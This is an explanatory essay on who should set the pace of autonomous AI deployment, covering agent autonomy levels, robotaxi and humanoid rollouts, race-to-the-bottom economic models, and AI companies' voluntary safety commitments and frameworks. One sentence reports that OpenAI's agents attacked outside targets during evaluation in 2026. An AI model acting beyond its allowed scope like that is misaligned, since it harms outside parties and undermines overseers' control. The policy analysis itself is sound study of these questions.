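# Who Should Set the Pace of Autonomous AI Deployment: Company Roadmaps and the Rules That Could Slow or Sequence Them

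## What counts as deploying an autonomous system, and who decides when it happens?

An autonomous AI system carries out a task with little or no human direction along the way. The main commercial examples are driverless taxis and software agents, which operate a computer to write code, search the web or fill in forms. Humanoid robots are a newer and much smaller business. Driverless taxis and humanoid robots are both embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Waymo and Tesla build these systems and mostly decide when to release a more autonomous version. People disagree about whether companies should make that decision. Those who want outside control point out that a company answers to its investors and competes with its rivals. Those who favor speed reply that delay also does harm when the new system is safer or more useful than what it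 replaces.

Deployment means putting a system to real use. The users may be the general public, a few selected customers, or the staff of the company that built it.

### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or approving each step, and capability is how well it does the work. The two tend to rise together, and some scales link them. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues in which systems reach higher autonomy as their general abilities improve. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that a developer can choose how much autonomy a system has without changing its capability. For example, a strong model that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while a program that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs in the background all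 day with nobody watching.

People give Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, very different amounts of freedom. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn that requirement off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic inferred a "deployment overhang", meaning that the models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

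The data cover one product, which programmers use more than anyone else. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did (in about 9% of turns, compared with 5%), so part of the change is a different style of supervision. Still, the finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to control the pace by controlling launches, because autonomy in use can rise substantially without a launch.

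### Levels for cars and levels for agents

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known scale today is for cars and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The US Department of Transportation and the United Nations have both adopted the SAE levels, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*.

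At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. The main change comes at Level 3, where the system does all the driving and the human only has to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system can manage without the human, "even if a human driver does not respond appropriately" to a prompt, in wording reproduced by Just Auto. It can do this only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, places, weather and speeds it was designed for. Level 5 has no such limit and covers any conditions a human driver could manage. Driverless taxis operate at Level 4.

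An SAE level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can run at Level 2 on one trip and Level 3 on the next. The level also describes the role the designers intended for the human, so someone who stops paying attention while using adaptive cruise control still counts as the driver under SAE's definitions. Companies don't have to release the levels in order and may go straight to Level 4.

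Feng and colleagues sort software agents into levels by the user's role. To show that the level is a choice, they keep one agent's model, tools and computer the same and ask it at every level to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarizes pages on demand. |
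| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide up a shared plan. The user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which areas to pursue. The user can comment or pause it but cannot take control. |
| L4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it needs something, such as a password or a yes to the report's format. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report alone. The user can read its log or shut it off. |

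The two scales use the same number for different degrees of autonomy. A Level 4 car does not need a human to respond within its domain, while an L4 agent still needs a person to approve some of its actions.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which a given agent may run, with a fresh review whenever the developer adds a tool or moves the agent to a new setting. To find the level, a tester would set a pass mark and let the agent try a set of tasks with no help. An agent that passes is L5. If it fails, the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and so on down the scale until it passes. But this procedure makes the level depend partly on capability. A clumsy agent that never asks for anything would fail the first round and earn a lower level, even though it would act entirely alone in use. The level also doesn't determine the risk. The same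 paper points out that an agent that can earn money after a single click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click.

Commercial products rarely have a single level of autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents. Within one chat product, ordinary conversation was L1 and a "deep research" mode ranged from L3 to L5. Agents that operate a web browser were mostly L4 or L5, and two of the five browser agents gave the user no easy way to step in before the task ended. On business platforms, a person typically sets up the agent step by step, but an incoming email can then start it with nobody involved. For four of the 30 products, the researchers found no documented way to stop the agent, though they relied on public documents and did not test the products. A product's release date is therefore a poor guide to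 how much autonomy the company is selling, because that can change with a new mode or default setting.

### From internal use to open weights

A developer can deploy a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) to wider and wider groups, but has fewer ways to withdraw it once it reaches the widest ones.

Companies deploy a model internally first, with their own staff using it for real work, including research on the next model. This use is already extensive. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor, according to a company disclosure reported by Fortune (2026). A company can end internal use whenever it likes, but outsiders have little means of knowing that it has begun. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal duties apply mainly when a company releases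 a system externally. However, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines more than 20 legal texts and concludes that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use. How far those laws apply to internal agents therefore depends partly on how regulators and courts interpret them.

With limited access, the company picks its users. Anthropic lets security teams apply for the advanced cyber abilities of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* is on general sale with safeguards that block or weaken its answers in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Similarly, in September 2026 Waymo began gradually opening driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa to people who had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

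General release opens the system to anyone who accepts the terms. If the model runs on computers that the developer controls, the developer can still tighten its filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) puts the letter at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer, though it disputed that the security flaw at issue justified the order. Access returned on July 1, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. So a company can withdraw a hosted model quickly even after it has reached, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people.

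Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is different because anyone who has them can run and modify the model on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that developers cannot recall them. Restraint by companies that keep their weights private may also provide only a limited delay, since *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year.

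Withdrawing access to a system does not undo what it did while people had it. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but it used its own model to classify them, and one bad action can matter more than thousands of harmless ones. Whatever agents contributed to the next model during internal use also remains. How easily a company can withdraw physical machines depends largely on who owns them. A robotaxi operator can park its fleet overnight, whereas a robot maker that has sold its robots must reach them in other people's buildings.

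### Roadmaps and what sets their dates

A commercial roadmap is a company's plan for which capabilities it will sell and when. OpenAI has made part of its roadmap public. The Decoder reported that in October 2025 the company set goals of having an AI with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It had chosen the target, defined what counted as an intern, and used its own metrics to decide that it had succeeded.

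*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report from unnamed sources that Waymo wants to grow from roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. According to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026), Elon Musk told investors on an October 2026 earnings call that Tesla would need at least a year to reach production of 20,000 Optimus humanoids a week. He expected the company to begin selling them to other businesses around the end of 2027.

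Investors' money strongly influences such dates. When Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, it promised to use the money to move "with unprecedented velocity" and to lay the groundwork for service in more than 20 additional cities that year. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) also makes a safety argument, citing a 90% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 127 million driverless miles. If that figure is right, expanding quickly prevents injuries as well as pleasing shareholders. Waymo served six metropolitan areas when it raised the money and had reached 14 cities by early September. It then borrowed $5 billion to keep expanding, and unlike shareholders' money, that debt has to be repaid on a schedule.

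Rivals push in the same direction. Semafor's *Robotaxi firms eye global expansion* (2026) covered Waymo's funding alongside the foreign expansion of the Chinese firms WeRide and Pony.ai. Revenue matters most to companies that have little of it. Agility Robotics, which was preparing to go public, charges employers about $500,000 to try its humanoid robot, Digit, in their operations.

Costs can delay a deployment or bring it forward. An agent that works for days and directs hundreds of helper agents uses computing power the whole time, so the price of computing limits how many customers can afford to leave one running. Anthropic cut that price with Fable 5.2, from $50 to $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Parts are a similar constraint for robot makers. IDC does not expect American humanoid builders to reach large-scale production until the end of 2028, and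 stresses how much they depend on China for motors, batteries and rare earths (*What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?*, 2026).

### The default, and how far things had gone by late 2026

In most places a company may release software when it chooses. The order against Fable 5 was an exception, and it relied on export-control powers that Congress did not write for judging AI releases. Anthropic objected to the order but said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. Driverless cars often need a permit to operate on public roads, which California grants in stages. Companies generally need no comparable permission to put humanoid robots in a warehouse or a home.

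The Remote Labor Index is a useful yardstick for agents. It gives AI systems real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the 20.8% of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These scores measure what agents can do, and the number actually doing such work could be far higher or lower. For robotaxis, the figure measures actual use. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state regulator data showing that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September 2026, its busiest month there.

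Humanoids are harder to count. The market research firm IDC put worldwide shipments at close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026), and TechNode (2026) gave about 19,100. They disagree more about where the robots went. IDC estimates that about 70% went to labs, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centers, while TechNode reports that more than 70% went to industrial and commercial applications. The firms may be classifying the same buyers differently. The known workplaces favor IDC's more modest picture of commercial use. Digit moves totes in a Georgia warehouse, and another company's robots spent 11 months loading sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant. Each deployment was limited to one task in one controlled area. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman,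 Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that most robots in use are still single-purpose factory machines, around 5 million of them.

Disputes about these systems tend to mix up three questions. The first is how fast deployment should go, for instance whether Waymo's fleet should grow fivefold in 14 months or over several years. The second is what order the steps should follow, such as whether outsiders should test a model before it works on its developer's own research, or whether a human should approve an agent's actions for a while before only observing them. The third is who decides. Companies already share that decision with users who turn off approval prompts and with governments that issue permits or, occasionally, suspend a product within hours. Answering one question doesn't settle the others. A permit system may fix the order of steps and leave the speed to the company, and a person who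 thinks driverless cars are arriving too slowly can still object to their makers alone setting the date.

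## Why might a company's best schedule differ from society's?

A company that chooses a release date weighs its own gains and losses, but society's best date also depends on the effects on everyone else, which economists call externalities. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian and its maker never has to pay, the injury is a negative externality, and the maker has too little reason to spend another six months testing. A driverless car that avoids a crash also protects the people in the other car, who paid nothing for it, and this positive externality can lead its maker to release too late. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) points out that economists of innovation have usually worried that firms adopt new technology too slowly. Whether companies release too early therefore depends on the size of the harms and benefits,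 and on how competition changes the incentives.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each have a new agent that they could release now or after a year of more testing. The table gives one company's profit for each combination of choices.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Release early | 10 | 6 |
| Wait | 7 | 2 |

If its rival waits, a company earns 10 by releasing early and 7 by waiting. If its rival releases early, the company earns 6 by doing the same and 2 by waiting. Both companies therefore release early and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 7 if both had waited. Each early release causes an expected harm of 5 to outsiders, so the total value to everyone is 2 when both release early (12 in profit minus 10 in harm), compared with 14 when both wait.

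In this example, both the companies and the public would gain from a binding agreement to wait. But if waiting together earned each company only 5, the companies would have no reason to agree, even though society would still be far better off (10 instead of 2). In both cases, a charge on early release slightly above the harm of 5 would lead each company to wait whatever its rival did. (At exactly 5, a company in the second case would earn the same from waiting as from releasing early if its rival waited.) Charging only one company would do much less, because it would wait and earn 2 while its rival released early and earned 10.

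The game leaves out what customers gain from having the product a year sooner. If each early release were worth more than 6 to customers beyond the price they paid, society would do best with both companies releasing early, despite the harm.

Repetition can also change the result. Suppose each company promises to wait as long as the other does, and to release early in every later round if the other breaks the deal. A company that breaks it gains 3 once and then loses 1 in each later round. The deal holds if both companies value the next round at least three-quarters as much as the current one. It fails if they expect a single release to decide who wins the market.

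### Races for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on its "enmity", e. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

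Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. The cost is an added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one in n if there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance when

safety = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. A larger μ also helps, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less.

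Better information usually makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a weak team then knows that it needs to take risks to win. The chance is also 67% if both teams know each other's capability as well, because the leader then cuts safety when its rival is close behind. But if skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team rarely wins a crowded race.

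This race has one finish line, and each team chooses its safety level once. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that real companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. They add that coming first is sometimes no advantage, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and watch each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leader stops to let safety knowledge catch up, even without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Because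 the firms consider only their own lost profits, they may race even when the public would find the risk unacceptable.

Here, openness makes restraint easier to sustain, the reverse of the earlier result. A firm that can hide its internal capabilities for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because the earlier model describes a one-shot race and this one a continuing race. In a one-shot race, a team mainly learns from information how much it could gain by cutting corners, while in a continuing race, rivals can also use it to notice when a firm speeds up and respond. The continuing race seems the better description of AI companies, since they release models repeatedly and watch each other closely, but they can still hide much of their internal use. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines firms that would stop only if their rivals stopped too. When they can't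 reliably see whether a rival has stopped, each keeps going and waits for the other to stop first.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the difference with a model in which three labs move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. Most of the improvement comes from ending the contest for first place. When this change is made first, it closes over 90% of the gap in risk, or 69% if the starting risk is 25%. Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common limit.

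These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan had to assume many of the other inputs. The 69 months is not society's best schedule either, because the calculation leaves out both customers' benefits and outsiders' losses. It also relies on safety research continuing during the delay. Without that research, a slower schedule would mean more time with dangerous systems that were no safer.

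Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and all players took account of their opponent's most recent move. Volunteers playing a game are weak evidence of how company boards behave, but they did respond to competition as the models predict.

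### When rivals can hold back

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, list five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely. Each condition corresponds to a number in the two-company game.

| Condition | Meaning | Change in the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to hold back | A higher probability that the rival waits |
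| Shared upside | Holding back together pays well | The 7 rises |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs little | The 2 rises |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a rival's restraint gains little | The 10 falls |
| Shared downside | Rushing together is bad for both | The 6 falls |

With the original numbers, a company earns more by releasing even if it is certain its rival will wait, so trust isn't enough to make it wait. Trust would matter if customers avoided rushed products, so that releasing against a rival that waits earned 6 instead of 10. A company would then do better to wait if it was more than 80% sure that its rival would wait too.

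Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they have not abandoned safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and customers make failures expensive. Industries can also police themselves, with mixed results. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, perhaps because a government regulator backs the nuclear body with real penalties.

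### Waiting to learn, or using it to learn

Even without any race, a firm may adopt a technology too early if it would bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy that can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one, sector by sector. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have seriously harmful uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors can switch back and others are stuck. Society should switch a sector only when

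extra output now > rate at which a disaster is likely to strike × chance of being stuck × lasting loss if stuck.

Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. In one example, people start with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming and expect that, if it is, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, their belief falls to about 8%. It is therefore best to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows, so adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

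If the damage is one to five times a sector's output and there is a one-in-two chance of being stuck with the technology, full adoption takes about 40 years when the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 when it adds 1.8 points. The better technology spreads more slowly because the damage grows with its abilities, and because a short delay matters less when future gains are so large. The result reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. The number of years depends on guesses about the risk, so the example is more useful for showing what matters than for setting a timetable.

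In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt AI too early, and sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, even if it severely damaged democracy. A uniform tax would slow adoption without fixing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely but makes high-risk ones wait until a set date.

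All of this assumes that society learns about harm at the same rate however many people use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where more use makes a hidden harm more likely to be discovered. Suppose a product provides a benefit of 1 a year but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 4 of harm a year. The expected loss in the first year is 0.2. Suppose also that a year of widespread use shows whether the product is harmful. If it is, the company withdraws it. If it is harmless, which is 70% likely, people gain another 1 in the second year. The expected gain over two years is 0.5, ignoring interest, so society should release the product despite the expected first-year loss. If nobody could withdraw it, the expected loss over the two years would be 0.4.

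So whether a company can withdraw its product matters a great deal. In Gans's model, learning by doing favors faster adoption if adoption is reversible. If it isn't, an optimistic planner should slow down, while a somewhat pessimistic one may want to start small to learn more. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, lists harms that are hard to judge without real use, such as misinformation, disruption to education and job losses. Laboratory tests can show whether a model helps someone write malware, but not how ten years of AI tutors will affect schoolchildren. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments that expose problems while people can still limit the damage.

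Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. Some side effects appear only when many people have used a technology for a long time, so neither a long wait nor a sudden mass release would reveal them. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can expand in each period and changes with new evidence, and prove that it gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has privately learned. The company can still go slower than the cap, or stop if it finds a worrying flaw. If it does, it probably has a good reason, because the company in their model is more eager to expand than society is.

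### The case for letting companies choose

Companies usually know the most about their own products. A developer sees test results, signs of misuse and customer complaints before outsiders do, and it can often respond the same day. A regulator with less information could easily be too strict or too lax, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. If one company misjudges when to deploy, its rivals can still choose differently, whereas a regulator's mistake affects the whole industry.

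A company also has selfish reasons to be careful. A bank that lets an AI agent move money is likely to drop the agent's supplier after one serious mistake. An unsafe product can damage a company's reputation and bring lawsuits or new regulation, and a company that expects to be in business for decades has a lot to lose. The people who work there may also care about what their products do, so many real companies may behave better than the profit-only companies in these models.

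Delay can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right about the cures, delaying the research by a year would mean a year of avoidable deaths. Delaying driverless cars could also mean avoidable deaths. Even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage useful work. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it seemed that product liability might be extended.

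Regulators tend to be too cautious because they can expect an inquiry if they approve a product that kills someone, but rarely hear from the people who would have been saved by a product they delayed. Large companies may also welcome expensive rules that keep out smaller rivals, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government efforts to slow AI would mainly protect incumbents. A strict national rule could also push development abroad, including to China.

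This case is strongest where customers notice failures and can switch to a competitor, and weaker where failures hurt people who aren't customers or where buyers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one. The threat of lawsuits also deters a company much less when the damage could exceed everything it owns, because it can't lose more than that. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt too early even though they know as much as the social planner, because someone else bears part of the loss.

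Amodei now wants companies to slow down, despite the benefits he expects from AI. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He believes today's models can, and that an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on companies using the time for that research.

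### Does slow adoption already solve the problem?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes the process they describe, in which researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organizations then change their procedures and rules. The last steps are slow because people and institutions change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore advise governments to make society more resilient and help AI spread, which suggests that a company's launch date matters less than it seems.

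Some of the 2026 evidence supports them. Anthropic found that users gave its coding agent less autonomy than it could handle, and IDC estimates that most new humanoid robots have not gone to ordinary workplaces. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also says that initial adoption of AI has been unprecedentedly fast, but that the picture of how deeply organizations use it is more complicated. It cites a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, though the trial dates from 2025 and coding agents have improved greatly since.

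However, adoption has been much faster inside the companies that build the technology. OpenAI's researchers already use more agent labor than human labor. An AI developer can put its own model to work without finding customers or waiting for another organization to change. Waymo's growth in 2026 shows that a physical service can expand quickly when one company owns the vehicles and runs the operation. People who expect fast adoption add that future agents may remove some of the obstacles by learning on the job and adapting to each workplace.

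Slow adoption by ordinary businesses also gives little protection against a harm that needs only one user. A criminal with a capable hacking agent doesn't have to wait for banks to reorganize. OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets in the summer of 2026 while the company was evaluating them. Slow adoption gives society time to adjust to changes in jobs and schools, but it can't replace safeguards against sudden damage.

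### Systems that nobody should build

Most of these arguments concern when to release a system. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli (2025) argue against ever building agents that can write and run their own code without preset limits. In their view, the risk to people grows as users hand over more control, and agents that leave some control with a person can provide many of the same benefits. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

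A later launch date wouldn't satisfy this objection. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector eventually adopts the new technology unless a disaster happens first, because enough years without one make the technology look safe. Mitchell and colleagues would still want a person in control after those years, since an agent can behave well for a long time and then fail in a situation it has never encountered. But human control has drawbacks too, and people who approve hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them. The prohibition Mitchell and colleagues want is also getting hard to maintain, because coding agents that run with full automatic approval already come close to what it would ban.

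### Which assumptions decide

The best answer depends on the deployment. An office assistant that runs on its developer's servers is easy to withdraw, and most of its failures hurt the customers who pay for it. Gans's argument for learning through use fits this case well, and the developer can reasonably choose the date. If a developer releases the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities, nobody can recall them, and the victims would be strangers. Acemoglu and Lensman's reasons for waiting apply in that case, provided that testing or time would reveal something useful.

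Robotaxis fall in between. Crashes injure outsiders, but the crashes are visible, courts can make the operator pay, and the operator can take its cars off the road overnight. That favors expanding in steps and checking the crash record before each step.

The case for outside control is strongest when a company uses a powerful model to build the next one. Customers can't see this work and so can't punish carelessness, rivals have strong reasons to keep up, and the public shares the worst risks. But the economic models used to justify speed limits on AI deployment assume a regulator who wants what society wants and can act on new evidence. If the actual regulator is slow, poorly informed or too close to the largest companies, a limit could keep the benefits from people without making anyone much safer.

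## Have companies slowed themselves when it cost them?

Since 2023, AI companies have repeatedly promised to test their models, guard them against theft and hold them back if they become too dangerous. If companies kept these promises even when it was expensive, others would have less reason to control the pace. Their record is mixed. They have adopted many useful safety practices, but mostly ones that don't delay a product, and two leading developers have rewritten their rules to take careless rivals into account. Companies have clearly chosen to wait in only a few cases, all recent, and the best documented come from Anthropic.

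### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their own models (attack them to find flaws), share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities and label AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to publish what their models could and couldn't do, study the risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer. None of the eight commitments sets a length for testing or requires a particular response when a model tests badly.

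Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored the 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

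The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Every company described its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Protection of model weights averaged 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

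A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well could score zero if it doesn't explain how. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. A company could also score 100% without delaying the release of any model.

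A second set of promises came on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new term for AI. The signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

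1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

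The accord creates no legal duties, though it allows that laws may eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The six companies already had several of the practices in place, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

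Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role and let the public check compliance. The accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments, which asked for protection of model weights from companies that mostly don't build models. It also adds outside audits, but the auditors report to the company's directors, and the accord sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. Auditors could find that all of a company's controls were working even if the company was doubling its speed.

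### Safety frameworks and careless rivals

Companies' own safety frameworks have more to do with pace, because they name capabilities that a model shouldn't have without stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that Anthropic might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

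OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capability. An internal safety group advises, but The Decoder notes that management makes the final decision. The framework covers severe harm, which *Preparedness Framework v2* defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

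In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may adjust its safety requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). The company said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

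The clause resembles the conditional promise in the repeated two-company game, except that OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's model is high-risk, whether the rival's safeguards are comparable to OpenAI's, and whether lowering OpenAI's own safeguards would do much harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for disinformation that could undermine democracy. The forum analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it contains so little about how OpenAI will evaluate its models.

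OpenAI updated its risk framework shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A shorter review can still be good, since automated tests can try thousands of prompts in the time a person takes to try a few. OpenAI planned to combine such tests with in-depth reviews. But people also need time to investigate unexpected results, and competition gives a company a reason to cut that time even if automated tests can't replace their work.

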